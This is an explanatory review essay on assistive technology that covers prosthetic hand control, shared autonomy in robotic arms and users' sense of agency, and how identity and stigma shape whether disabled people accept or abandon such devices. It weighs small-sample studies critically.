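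Practice reduces the effort of controlling a device. Jabban and colleagues asked people to rate how much thought their prosthesis required, from 0 (they could hold a conversation while using it) to 5 (they could do nothing else). Ratings fell by an average of 1.38 points after practice, although people rated their early effort from memory.

### Pattern recognition outside the laboratory

Four of the 15 wearers in the interviews by Franzke and colleagues had also tried pattern recognition, for 10 to 50 hours each. All four said it was faster and felt more natural when it worked. One used a fine pinch grip much more often because he no longer had to switch to it. But all four found it unreliable in everyday conditions. One did heavy work, such as carrying bags of potatoes, and the weight hanging from the hand quickly disrupted his control.

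A longer trial used the DEKA Arm. People in earlier trials had controlled it mainly by tilting their feet, with motion sensors on their shoes. Resnik, Acluche and Klinger (2018), in *User experience of controlling the DEKA Arm with EMG pattern recognition*, connected the arm to a commercial pattern recognition system. Twelve people began training in the laboratory, eight took the arm home for up to 12 weeks, and seven finished. Of those seven, one did not use the arm in the last nine weeks, another did not use it in the last six, and a third used it for only one hour in the last three. Six of the seven already had their own prosthesis. Four of those six preferred its controls to the DEKA Arm's, and the other two had no preference.

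The DEKA Arm has more powered joints than most prosthetic arms, and each joint needs a separate muscle pattern for each direction of movement. One man who had lost his arm above the elbow counted about 11 patterns and called the arm "very mentally taxing". Another stopped wearing it soon after an upgrade added two more controls. A third said he dropped his utensil because the hand opened when he told it to close.

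As their muscles tired, people found it harder to produce distinct patterns, and the arm misread them more often. One man responded by contracting his muscles harder, which tired him further. Recalibrating could restore control, but one participant sometimes had to do it six or seven times in a row.

Control wasn't the only problem. Most participants complained about the arm's weight or bulk, and those who took it home had it repaired nearly four times on average. One man said the hand broke every time he mowed the lawn. The trial therefore can't show how many people would have kept wearing a lighter, sturdier arm with the same controls. One participant who had struggled with pattern recognition expected it to work very well on a simpler hand.

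Pattern recognition did better in another study, the randomised trial *Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control for Transhumeral Amputees*. People who had lost an arm above the elbow performed better with it than with direct control, in which each muscle signal drives one movement. According to Franzke and colleagues, seven of the eight participants preferred pattern recognition. All eight participants had undergone surgery that reroutes nerves from the missing hand to remaining muscles, which gives the electrodes more signals to detect.

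But a more natural way of giving commands doesn't always produce better results. Caldas and colleagues describe comparisons on the DEKA Arm in which foot sensors scored better than pattern recognition on dexterity and satisfaction, although people reported more pain with the foot sensors. One participant in the home trial had hated the foot sensors and would use only pattern recognition.

### Sharing control of the grip

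Pattern recognition saves the wearer from switching, but they still have to judge how far to close the fingers. Marshall Trout, Jacob George and colleagues at the University of Utah built a hand that partly automates this, and published their results in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to the university, they fitted a commercial bionic hand with fingertips that detect nearby objects optically and measure pressure, and that can detect a cotton ball landing on them. The researchers then trained a neural network on the proximity readings so that each finger would move just far enough to make contact. Because each finger has its own sensor, the fingers can stop at different points around an uneven object.

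The wearer also has to be able to let go, so the hand combines the wearer's command with the software's. EMJ's *AI Innovation Greatly Enhances Bionic Hand Control* describes the combined command as a weighted sum whose weights change.

The software's share of control has to fall when the wearer wants to let go of an object. In an invented example, the wearer's muscle signals would close a finger 90% of the way, but the sensors detect that it will meet the cup at 60%. If the software's command counts for 80% and the wearer's for 20%, the finger closes to 66% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90). With the same weights, a command to open the finger completely would leave it 48% closed, and the wearer couldn't put the cup down. Trout said the team didn't want "the user fighting the machine for control".

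Four people who had lost a hand below the elbow tried the system. Trout told NPR (Michigan Public, 2025) that with shared control they could "very reliably" grasp a cup and pretend to take a sip. Without it, they crushed or dropped the cup every time. PsyPost's *New AI system reduces the mental effort of using bionic hands* reports that, in two further tests, people using shared control were much less likely to break a fragile object, and they held a large ball for longer and dropped it less often.

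To measure mental effort, the researchers had participants press a button whenever they felt a small vibration on the collarbone or hip while they were grasping objects. People tend to respond more slowly, or miss the vibration, when the grasp takes more attention. Shared control reduced the mental burden and, according to Nature Asia (2025), did not increase the physical burden. Participants also managed everyday tasks without extensive training.

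The researchers compared the hand with and without its automation. The difference for the cup was almost as large as it could be, but only four people took part. The comparison also doesn't show that the automated hand would work better than a body-powered hook, whose cable lets the wearer feel the grip. Trout says that nearly half of all users abandon their prosthesis, often because of poor control and mental burden. That rate is at the high end of estimates for people who have lost one arm. Sharing control of the grip also wouldn't make the hand any lighter.

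### Taking the arm home

People may stop wearing a prosthetic hand even if they can control it well in a laboratory. Simon, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Myoelectric prosthesis hand grasp control following targeted muscle reinnervation*, gave people a hand controlled by pattern recognition to use at home before and after nerve-rerouting surgery, and tested them in the laboratory after each period of home use. They analysed results from seven people, one of whom missed the last period.

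During the first two periods, participants had to average at least two hours of use a day. They switched the hand on during about 51 of 70 days before surgery and 43 of 73 days after it. The last period had no minimum, and they switched it on during only about 21 of 119 days. Yet their test scores were best at the end. On one test of everyday hand function, the average rose from 36 before surgery to 48 after the last period, so the scores did not indicate how little participants would choose to use the hand. Participants could also wear their own prostheses, some of which had a powered wrist or a hook, and may have used those on the other days.

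Another Utah project is now testing an arm in daily life. MIT Technology Review's *The next generation of bionic hands is here* (2026) reports that Avi Davidson, a 33-year-old trauma therapist, is the ninth person to receive the university's experimental implant and the first to take the arm home. The system uses electrodes in the nerves and muscles of what remains of his arm, according to the Utah NeuroRobotics Lab. The electrodes carry his commands to a LUKE arm, the commercial version of the DEKA Arm, and let him feel pressure from its hand. He will use it at home for a year, according to KSL's *Bionic hands aren't just for Luke Skywalker*. People using other systems have already taken home arms that gave them a sense of touch.

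Researchers choose the tasks in a laboratory, and engineers are there to fix problems, but at home Davidson can choose not to wear the arm. A record of when and why he wears it could show which tasks make it worth putting on, how well it works in heat and sweat, and whether he still uses it once the novelty has worn off. The researchers also want to learn how the arm affects his well-being and nervous system.

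We can't estimate an abandonment rate from one person, and Davidson is an unusually committed user. He volunteered without pay to help others and agreed to operations to insert and later remove the implant, so he may keep using the device when other people would give up. He also has to return it when the trial ends, so stopping then will not count as abandonment.

The Utah team plans to combine this kind of nerve connection with the shared-control hand. *Haptic Shared Control Improves Neural Efficiency During Myoelectric Prosthesis Use* (2022) tested a different design in the laboratory. The controller learned to imitate the wearer's own way of grasping, and the wearer felt vibrations that indicated what the hand was doing. People performed well with less mental effort, as measured by brain imaging.

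Sam Matagi, who lost both hands in a power line accident, tried the Utah shared-control hand. In KSL's *University of Utah engineers build bionic hand with an AI brain*, he says it was like having "a crane operator inside your arm". Wearers of prosthetic hands complain about having to watch the hand and guess how hard it is gripping. In the Utah tests, automation took over much of that work, though some people may feel less in control when a machine acts for them.

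## When do users refuse automated help?

People most often turn down automated help when they can manage a task without it. Those who can't manage tend to want more help, though many still want to be able to step in. The evidence comes mainly from short experiments with robot arms. None had more than 24 participants, and several tested few or no disabled people.

Researchers study these choices partly through the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an action. Shared autonomy can weaken this sense because the arm no longer does exactly what the user told it to.

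### How software blends two commands

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, use a rule that many shared-autonomy systems follow:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The number α (alpha) ranges from 0, where control is manual, to 1, where it is automatic. The Utah hand used a similar weighted sum to set how far each finger closed. For a robot arm, the commands are movements in a particular direction.

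Suppose a man is steering a robotic arm towards a cup. He pushes the joystick right to go around a jug, while the software commands the arm to move up with equal force. The table shows where the arm goes.

| α | Share of movement to the right | Share of movement upwards | Angle away from the user's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 18° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45° |
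| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 72° |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 90° |

Collier and colleagues call the angle in the last column the disagreement angle. It depends on both α and how far apart the two commands are. If the man and the software both steer upwards, the angle is zero at every setting. If their directions differ by only 20 degrees, the arm moves about 15 degrees away from his direction at α = 0.75, less than the 18 degrees in the table at α = 0.25. Software that predicts his aim well can therefore do most of the steering and still move the arm roughly where he points it.

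Collier and colleagues propose the disagreement angle as a proxy for a lost sense of agency. They base this on the comparator model from cognitive science, which holds that people compare the result they expect from an action with the result they get, and that a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. Someone who pushes right expects the arm to go right, so a larger angle should mean a larger mismatch. Unlike questionnaire answers collected after the task, the angle can be calculated while the arm is moving. An arm could in principle use it to reduce its help before the user becomes frustrated.

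In their experiment, large angles mostly occurred when people reported a weak sense of agency. But this is only indirect support, because the comparator model describes the immediate feeling of control, while the questionnaire recorded people's considered judgement afterwards. The angle also doesn't show whether the user welcomes or resents a correction. It may be just as large when the software steers his arm away from a hot pan as when it steers his arm away from the cup he wants.

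Most systems set α according to how confident the software is about what the user is reaching for. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) describes a robotic arm in which confidence rises as the gripper gets closer to an object and as the user's command agrees more with the software's planned movement. The software gives no help below a lower confidence threshold and its maximum help above an upper one, and α rises linearly between them. With invented thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8 and a maximum α of 0.6, a confidence of 0.55 would give an α of 0.3. The user can regain some control by pushing the joystick away from the object, which lowers the software's confidence.

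### Does more automation weaken the sense of agency?

Collier and colleagues tested this with 24 people, who steered a robot arm towards a small can. They set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants which, then asked how much control participants felt they had over the arm. Sense of agency fell on all four questions as α rose. Most people could detect a difference in α of 0.2, but not 0.1.

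Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick. The joystick controlled the arm's speed but not its direction, which probably explains why people felt they weren't steering.

People also reported a stronger sense of agency when the arm took a longer path to the can, with a correlation of 0.52. Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between agency and efficiency. But a higher α, meaning more automation, both straightened the path and weakened the sense of agency, so the correlation doesn't show that efficient movement itself makes people feel less in control. Someone skilled with a joystick might take a short path and feel entirely responsible for it. In some trials with a high α, the arm took a nearly ideal path and the participant still rated their sense of agency above neutral.

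The researchers recruited participants through their university's research centre, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. They did not recruit a sample of disabled people, and they warn that their findings can't be applied directly to disabled users.

According to *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, people in other experiments reported more agency when help improved their control of an erratic system, such as one with unpredictable delays, even if they knew they were getting help. The effect may disappear when people already feel firmly in control. Someone whose hand shakes on the joystick may therefore feel more agency with help that would make someone with a steady hand feel less, though these experiments did not test that.

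The timing of help also affects how much in control people feel. In a simulated emergency, a driver may feel that the car braked for them if it brakes before they can react. When researchers delayed the automatic braking slightly in an experiment described in the same source, people still performed better than without help, and they felt about as much in control as when they braked alone.

### Three weeks with a robot arm

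*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. Most could not pick up any of the six test objects without help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to control a robot arm in one of two modes. In automatic mode, the user clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm grasped it. In manual mode, the user moved and turned the gripper with separate commands. Each person had a one- to two-hour session every week for three weeks.

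In the journal version of the study, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), the manual group improved with practice and by the end took about as long as the automatic group. But the manual mode still required significantly more effort.

Still, the manual group rated the arm slightly higher on PIADS, a questionnaire about how a device affects competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Their mean was 2.19 on a scale from -3 to +3, compared with 2.00 for the automatic group. In interviews, users said they could benefit from the automation but liked being in charge when they steered manually.

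The gap of 0.19 is too small to show that people prefer manual control. With about five people in each group, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.3, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The automatic group also scored higher on self-esteem (1.90 against 1.70), but we would expect it to score lower if steering the arm made people prouder of what they had done. Each person used only one mode, so nobody chose between the two.

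Users' satisfaction fell more with the machine's errors than with their own. In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks to finish their tasks were much less satisfied (r = -0.90). In the manual group, the link was weak (r = -0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the machine's. This seems plausible, because people in the manual group could practise steering the arm, but those in the automatic group could only click again when it missed the cup. But the groups were so small that one or two people could produce a difference like this, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the number of errors.

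### The settings people choose

When people can set the amount of help, they don't always choose the fastest setting. Gopinath and colleagues asked 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, to steer a robot arm towards objects on a table. Participants first tried manual control and three fixed levels of help. They then asked an operator for "more" or "a little less" help until they were satisfied, and the operator adjusted the thresholds and the maximum level of help (α) in response.

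The researchers left the choice to users because they doubted that anyone could write down everything a user cares about. Software can minimise the time a task takes, but it has no formula for measuring comfort or independence.

Each person did this for two tasks, for 34 rounds in all. In 7 rounds, the chosen setting was clearly slower than the maximum level of help, and in 14 it required more switching between joystick modes. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not simply minimising time or effort. However, in the other 27 rounds the chosen setting was not clearly slower. Some participants may also have misjudged which setting was faster, because they had tried each one only briefly.

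On the second task, people with spinal cord injuries asked for more help on average, and their performance improved. Uninjured people asked for less, even though this made their performance worse. Only four participants were injured, but the difference suggests that an engineer who tests an arm on uninjured colleagues could set the help too low for the people who will use it.

Collier and colleagues also let participants choose α, using a dial they could turn at any time. The participants picked up a water bottle or lifted a golf ball off a tee, and the researchers told them that speed did not matter. The dial started at 0.5. In 53.6% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or close to 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials the participant did not change the setting after the trial began. Participants may have liked an even split, or they may not have wanted to think about a dial while steering.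 The researchers acknowledge that the default could have influenced participants' choices.

When people chose an extreme, they usually chose automation, with about 20% of trials close to α = 1 and 4.7% at α = 0. Some people chose the settings that had given participants the weakest sense of agency, even though they had no reason to hurry. Each person completed only eight trials, so a few people could account for most of the trials at either extreme.

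Wheelchair users were more cautious in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, where Goldau, Pascher and colleagues asked 24 of them how much automation they wanted, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). All but one had limited or no use of their arms and hands. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels, because they wanted to remain independent of technical devices. Yet they generally agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential. They had just used a robotic arm that suggested directions for them to accept, and had not tried a fully automatic one, so they were partly rating something they had to imagine.

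### Eating with a robot

When people decide whether to accept automated help with eating, the alternative matters a lot. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a robot arm that picks up fruit with a fork and brings it to the user's mouth. Ten people with limited movement tried it in person, and eight more watched videos of an actor using it.

In the least automated mode, the user chose how the fork should pierce the fruit and how and when it should approach the mouth. In three other modes, the software took over one of these choices. In some trials, the researchers deliberately made the robot fail, for example when picking up the fruit, and then recover on the next attempt.

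Participants did not significantly prefer any level of automation, but with so few people, a real preference could have gone undetected, and opposite preferences could have cancelled out. One participant with a very high spinal injury wanted to give a single command and let the robot do the rest, but also wanted to control its speed, explaining that "everyone feeds themselves in life at different speeds." Another preferred automation for most things, but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed if it failed to pick up the food.

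Even the least automated mode planned and carried out the arm's movements for people, so the results can't show whether they would choose manual control for eating. One man in the study who had used a robot arm with no automation said that feeding himself one piece of fruit took about 45 minutes, whereas the average trial in the experiment took a minute and a half.

People said they would tolerate errors about 30% of the time when the robot picked up food and 25% of the time when it brought food to their mouth. In a meal of 20 bites, that is about six failed attempts to pick up food. One participant said they would use the robot despite its limitations because it "totally beats going hungry". By contrast, the prosthesis wearer who second-guessed his hand was worried about errors only 5% or 10% of the time. He could use his other hand, but a person who can't feed herself may have to wait for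 a caregiver.

People reported these tolerances after only a short session, in which the robot recovered after a single failed attempt and an operator sat beside it, ready to stop it. They might be less patient if they were home alone and the robot dropped the same strawberry four times.

Participants with greater impairment gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy (p < 0.03). They may have wanted more automation, but they also rated the system as more useful in general, so they may just have had more use for a feeding robot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with less impairment expected more of the robot's performance.

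### Do users prefer control to performance?

The strongest evidence that users refuse automated help comes from ten American veterans at the National Veterans Wheelchair Games. For *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) had the veterans use a robot arm to measure out popcorn kernels, pour them into a jug and put on the lid. In one version, the veterans moved the arm near an object and pressed a touchscreen to start an automatic sequence. In the other, they did everything with a joystick.

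Using the joystick alone took 940 seconds on average and required 165 mode switches, compared with 328 seconds and 17 switches with the automation. Yet seven of the ten participants preferred the joystick. The other three preferred a version in which they could ask for help at any point, with a researcher standing in for the software. One veteran said of the joystick, "it makes me feel more independent, that I'm actually doing it."

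These veterans had less to gain from the automation than most people who own such an arm. Eight could already drink from a cup unaided, and six could pour their own drinks. They had also come to a sporting event, which tends to attract competitive people. All of them tried the automation before using the joystick for the whole task, so they may have enjoyed the joystick partly because they had already learned the task.

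*Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment by the same group, tested 12 people on making popcorn and getting a drink. The automation saved time, reduced workload and helped them succeed more often. Six preferred it, five preferred manual control and one had no preference. Seven of the 12 had moderate or severe difficulty with everyday self-care, which may explain why more of them welcomed the help than in the earlier experiment, but the difference could also be due to chance.

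In an experiment with a prosthetic hand, most people didn't choose manual control even when it gave them both control and performance, which suggests that users don't simply prefer control to performance. *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (Zaman, Shi and Jiang, 2025) tested a hand with a camera at the wrist and software that could close it around an object and later let go. In two of the three modes, the wearer could also trigger the hand by flapping an elbow, which a motion sensor detected. Twelve people compared the modes, and only one of them had a limb difference.

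| Mode | Who starts the grasp | Who starts the release | Success rate | Feeling of control (1 to 5) | Preferred for daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Software | Software | 85.9% | 2.25 | 37.5% |
| Hybrid | Software | User | 93.3% | 3.25 | 37.5% |
| Manual | User | User | 95.3% | 4.17 | 25% |

Manual control had the highest success rate and gave people the strongest feeling of control, but the fewest people wanted it for daily use. Zaman and colleagues attribute this to the effort of making a gesture for every grasp and release. The automatic mode also seemed faster. Several participants were fascinated by its human-like movements, so its appeal might fade with familiarity. The difference in preference is tiny: manual control got 3 of 12 votes and the other two modes got 4.5 each, with ties split between modes.

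People therefore differ in whether they prefer control to performance. Some will take nearly three times as long over a task to do it themselves, so a designer can't infer what users want from speed and success rates. Others readily give up control if it saves effort. The person's alternatives seem to matter most, since the veterans who could already pour a drink lost little by refusing help, while refusing would have left one man needing 45 minutes for a piece of fruit.

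Later work has also overstated the evidence for manual control. Goldau and colleagues cite the experiment by Kim and colleagues as finding significantly higher satisfaction with manual control. But the 2010 paper reports no significance test for the difference in PIADS scores, and the 2012 abstract states only that automation did not raise satisfaction enough to match the effort it saved.

### Being able to override the machine

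A person can control what a machine does without steering every movement. The feeding-robot user who wanted to give only one command still wanted to set the robot's speed. For such people, being able to start, stop or correct the machine may matter more than how much of the work it does.

In the prosthetic hand experiment, most of the benefit of user control came when people let go of objects. The automatic hand grasped objects about as reliably as the others, but released them successfully only 78% of the time, compared with about 96% when the wearer triggered the release. A camera can show that an object is close to a table, but not whether the wearer wants to put it down. In the hybrid mode, the wearer decided only when to let go, and people rated this mode the easiest to use.

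Zaman and colleagues also built an override mode, in which the hand worked automatically but a gesture immediately reversed whatever it was doing. The participant with a limb difference tried it informally and preferred it to the other three modes. He had said that manual control was the most comfortable because it was predictable, but that he would choose automation for daily use if it became more reliable. An override could give him some of that predictability while keeping the automation, though one man's informal trial can't show how well it would work for others.

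Who directs a robot may matter more to users than whether it acts by itself. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people rated how much agency they would feel with four imagined household robots. They expected to feel about 0.9 points less agency, on a five-point scale, with a robot that learned from their demonstrations and then acted automatically than with one they steered themselves. The drop was about 2 points for a robot that a professional steered remotely, even though it had no automation, and about as large for a fully automatic robot programmed by its manufacturer.

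The robot that learned from demonstrations also came with a controller that let the user take over, so the survey can't show whether people valued teaching it, being able to override it, or both. The participants were students and other young adults who had never used these robots and were not recruited on the basis of disability. When they imagined riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they wanted more control.

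Styler and colleagues found something similar among the veterans, several of whom liked automation as a backup. One would use it when sick or unable to move well. Another liked knowing that the computer could help if he got stuck, and that he could also fix the problem himself. A fixed level of automation can't suit a user on both good days and bad ones. Some of the wheelchair users Goldau and colleagues interviewed also wanted a manual option alongside the arm's suggestions, particularly when they couldn't tell what the arm was about to do.

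This evidence is only suggestive, because none of these experiments kept the level of automation the same and changed only whether people could override it. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* notes that most experiments with physically assistive robots test only one level of automation, so even comparisons between levels are scarce.

An override still requires the user to watch the machine, notice a mistake and respond in time, which brings back some of the work that the automation was meant to remove. Someone who operates a switch with her head may not be able to stop a fork before it reaches her face. A robotic arm that pauses for her approval before the risky part of a movement may be more useful to her than one she can interrupt.

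The way a machine offers help can also put people off. In the popcorn experiment, the researchers told one veteran that he could hand over control by saying "robot takeover". He replied, "I'm not a coward." Styler and colleagues suggest that words such as "help" and "takeover" could discourage people from using the automation. He objected to what asking for help would imply about him, which a faster or more accurate arm would not have changed.

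## How do identity and other people's reactions affect use?

The veteran who refused a "robot takeover" cared about what accepting help would imply about him. Many disabled people have similar concerns about being seen with a device. Some want a device that nobody notices, while others want strangers to know they are disabled. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with small groups, which can show how these feelings affect use but not how often they lead people to abandon a device.

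### Being marked as disabled

For *In the Shadow of Misperception*, Shinohara and Wobbrock (2011) interviewed 20 people about using assistive technology around others. Nineteen had impaired sight, hearing or both, and one had cerebral palsy and spoke through a communication device.

A 72-year-old retired professor who was losing her sight used magnifying glasses and an iPad but refused to use a white cane because it "marks you out as different". Most people who met her did not know she had trouble seeing, and she preferred that. A salesman felt similarly about hearing aids, which reminded him of people's grandfathers, although he thought everyone accepted glasses. Another woman, blind from birth, was matter-of-fact about her blindness but took a long time to accept a hearing aid because she feared it would "look awful".

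People felt most self-conscious if they could otherwise pass as non-disabled, or if their device looked or sounded unlike an ordinary one. A blind man liked the iPhone because everyone else used it too. His $6,000 electronic note-taker came with bright earbuds that a sighted friend called awful, and he suspected the manufacturer thought blind customers wouldn't care.

Shinohara and Wobbrock found that other people commonly made two mistakes about assistive devices, thinking either that a device removed the disability or that disabled people were helpless without their devices. As an example of the first, when a woman who had lost her sight talked to a friend about being disabled, the friend replied, "well, you have your VoiceNote", meaning her talking note-taker. Participants also described strangers who grabbed or pushed them to help. One woman with low vision received emails in such large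 type that she had to readjust her magnification software.

Hiding a disability can also be a sensible precaution. The woman with the VoiceNote had hidden her failing sight from her employer in the 1980s because she had seen disabled people lose their jobs. A less noticeable device might have helped her at work, but it would not have made her employer treat disabled workers more fairly.

### Wanting the difference to show

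One of the women Shinohara and Wobbrock interviewed had refused a white cane at school because it made her stand out. She later called it "one of the most empowering things", because drivers who see it know to give her a few more seconds to cross the road. A navigation aid that hid her blindness would remove that protection. But a blind man in the same study kept his gadgets out of sight because he feared they would attract thieves.

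People also disagree about whether an artificial limb should look real. Ju, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A User-Driven Approach to Prosthetic Upper Limb Development in Korea*, analysed questionnaires from 59 people who had lost all or part of an arm or hand. Of the 52 prostheses whose colour they recorded, 50 were skin-coloured, one was black and one was grey. Respondents said they usually wore gloves or kept the prosthetic hand in a pocket.

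Ju and colleagues conclude that most Korean users prefer an inconspicuous colour. The gloves and pockets support this, but the colour count is weaker evidence than it looks. About 70% of the prostheses in use were cosmetic hands, which manufacturers make to resemble real ones, and respondents reported the colour they had rather than the one they would choose from a full range. They rated the importance of colour in choosing a cosmetic hand at 4.38 out of 5, slightly below weight (4.56) and ease of putting it on and taking it off (4.63).

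Other people choose prosthetic limbs that are obviously artificial. A photograph in Kinross's *What needs fixing?* shows Ashley Shew, a philosopher of technology at Virginia Tech who lost part of a leg to cancer, wearing a brightly coloured prosthetic leg. In Electric Literature's *The Promise of Prosthetics Is a Curse*, an amputee praises a couple who sew stretchy fabric covers for prosthetic sockets at home. The writer also wants to be able to take the leg off without worrying that people will think differently of them.

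These individual cases show that a manufacturer who treated the Korean figure as a universal preference would disappoint some customers, though we can't estimate from them how many people want a visible prosthesis.

### Replacing a skill

The people Shinohara and Wobbrock interviewed wanted the same access to information as everyone else, but they also thought they should keep skills such as sign language and the techniques blind people learn for getting around. Building a device to make such a skill unnecessary can imply that the skill was only ever a poor substitute.

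*Disability Dongle*, an essay by the designer Liz Jackson and co-authors on CASTAC's anthropology blog, describes repeated attempts to replace the white cane with vibrating shoes. The makers of one shoe, Lechal, presented it as a problem that the cane had changed little in a century. ABC News reported that another, invented by students in Texas, would "eliminate the need for the blind to use canes". The essay quotes the blind technologist Alex Lee, who thinks the cane may be "unimprovable".

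Lechal did badly, with an average Amazon rating of 2.5 out of 5 once Jackson and co-authors had excluded unverified reviews. Most of the remaining reviewers reported serious problems with using it, particularly for navigation, so its poor reception doesn't show that blind people rejected it out of pride in their cane skills. Pride in a skill is easier to see in the Dutch teenagers who felt faster and more skilful without a prosthetic arm, though they also had practical reasons for leaving it off, such as its weight.

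Jang and colleagues cite research recommending that communication aids add to a person's abilities instead of replacing them. The same concern arises when AI drafts a disabled speaker's words.

### Feeling foreign to the body

*Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* describes interviews with three Swedish men whose artificial arms attach to the bone and connect to electrodes in their muscles and around their nerves. All three had previously worn myoelectric arms with electrodes on the skin. One, a former seaman who had lived without a prosthesis for nearly twelve years, said his earlier arm "was like a foreign object" and that he was almost surprised whenever he saw it. Electrical interference could make another man's arm drop things or bend at the elbow when he walked past a stove.

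The implanted electrodes stopped the interference, and all three men came to trust their arms more. The seaman would now carry a full wine glass, which he would never have done before, and he calls the prosthesis his own arm. The arms also sent sensations to the nerves, but two of the men said these added little, so reliable control seems to have mattered more than touch.

A prosthetic arm can feel like part of the body without becoming part of a person's identity. One man said his prosthesis "is me" and compared it to glasses, but when the interviewer asked whether it was part of his self, he answered, "Maybe not that far". He had also become less comfortable being seen without it. Another man said he didn't feel like himself when he took his off. The feeling of ownership depended partly on the arm working, and the seaman got angry at his when it broke.

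The three men were the first people to live with this system, and they had unusually close contact with its developers. One of the two researchers had received funding linked to the company that holds a patent on the implant, but the one who did the interviews had no such tie. The men could compare their new arms with their old ones, but the bone attachments they had received earlier had already made their arms more comfortable. The interviews therefore can't show how much the electrodes alone would change another person's sense of self, or whether they would keep that person from abandoning an arm.

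### Does self-image cause abandonment?

Hocking (1999), an occupational therapist in New Zealand, observed that most proposals for reducing abandonment relied on training and follow-up, as if people gave up devices because they lacked skill or confidence. She argued that abandonment also depends on whether people see themselves as disabled, and on their identity more broadly. If Hocking is right, more lessons would not persuade the retired professor to use a white cane, because she objects to what other people would infer from it.

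Hocking based her advice to therapists on ideas from psychology, the social sciences and consumer research. Shinohara and Wobbrock's later interviews partly support her, since several people had refused a cane or a hearing aid because of how it would make them look. But participants generally kept using their devices even when they felt self-conscious, because access mattered more. One man did abandon his electronic note-taker at work, but that was because it was incompatible with his employer's software.

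Interviews like these could underestimate the effect of self-image. Shinohara and Wobbrock recruited through the mailing lists of assistive technology centres, which probably reach few people who have given up on devices altogether. People may also be reluctant to admit that appearance matters to them. The Swedish man who compared his arm to glasses liked to act as if he didn't care how he looked, but he said of the arm's effect on his self-esteem, "It means more than I admit."

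In surveys, appearance usually ranks below comfort and weight as a reason for giving up a prosthetic arm. The Korean survey seems to be an exception, because design complaints top its list of reasons for stopping. But it reports seven such complaints from six people who had stopped, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

It also matters when people are asked about a device, because their feelings can change. *Feeling valued*, a paper on students with disabilities in higher education, cites research in which people first saw a device as a reminder of their limitations and later as a source of power. The view of the woman who refused a cane at school changed in the same way. Researchers could test Hocking's argument better by asking people how they feel about a device when they receive it, then checking a year later who still uses it. They would also have to record comfort and usefulness,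 since someone who dislikes how a hearing aid looks may stop using it because it whistles.

### Should a device make someone look normal?

In *Ask Disabled People What They Want. It's Not Always Technology*, Shew argues that "technoableism", a term she coined for the belief that technology can and should eliminate disability, presents disabled people as defective even when its proponents claim to empower them. It also draws attention away from other obstacles. For example, her friend Jill used a wheelchair and had a van with a lift, but one day a stranger parked in the space Jill needed to get into the van. Neither the apartment managers nor the police would remove the car, so Jill missed an event at the library. A more advanced wheelchair would not have got her there.

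In another excerpt from her book, published in Public Seminar (2023), Shew contrasts wheelchairs with exoskeletons, powered frames that help people walk or climb stairs. An exoskeleton adapts the person to a building with stairs, while a wheelchair user needs the building to have a ramp or lift. Shew observes that mainstream media cover devices meant for walking or climbing stairs, such as exoskeletons, more often than other mobility devices.

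Jackson calls many such inventions "disability dongles", defined in *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle* (2019) as elegant, well-meant but useless solutions to problems disabled people never knew they had. The Daily Beast's *The Tech Industry’s Sudden Interest in Disabled People Is Hollow Inspiration Porn* applies the term to a $40,536 stair-climbing wheelchair, which the writer wasn't sure would fit in her car.

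The CASTAC essay also criticises a Stanford project that explored whether Google Glass could help teach autistic children to make eye contact and recognise emotions. Jackson and co-authors object that the researchers treated the children's behaviour, rather than other people's expectations, as the problem. This objection is stronger for eye contact, which may mainly make a child look more typical, than for recognising emotions, which some children might want help with. In *Ableism, Technoableism, and Future AI*, Shew similarly argues that assumptions about how bodies and minds should work shape people's ideas of who will benefit from AI.

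Many disabled people do want technology to restore function. The Swedish men said their new arms made them feel less "handicapped", their own word, and they were glad to do more of the cooking, gardening and snow shovelling. Murray (2004) notes that many people consider a prosthesis necessary for a nearly normal appearance as well as for independence. A blind woman interviewed by Shinohara and Wobbrock called her technology a "lifeline" because a scanner let her read books she could not get otherwise.

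Shew uses a prosthetic leg and a walker herself, so she would not object to any of this. According to Amplitude, a magazine for amputees, she distinguishes technology that pushes disabled people towards non-disabled standards from technology that frees them to live as they choose. This distinction is harder to apply when someone chooses to look non-disabled. A man with one hand may want a lifelike prosthetic because strangers stare at him on the bus. A critic could reasonably say that the strangers should stop staring, but he has to take the bus in the meantime, and refusing him the prosthetic on principle would take away his choice.

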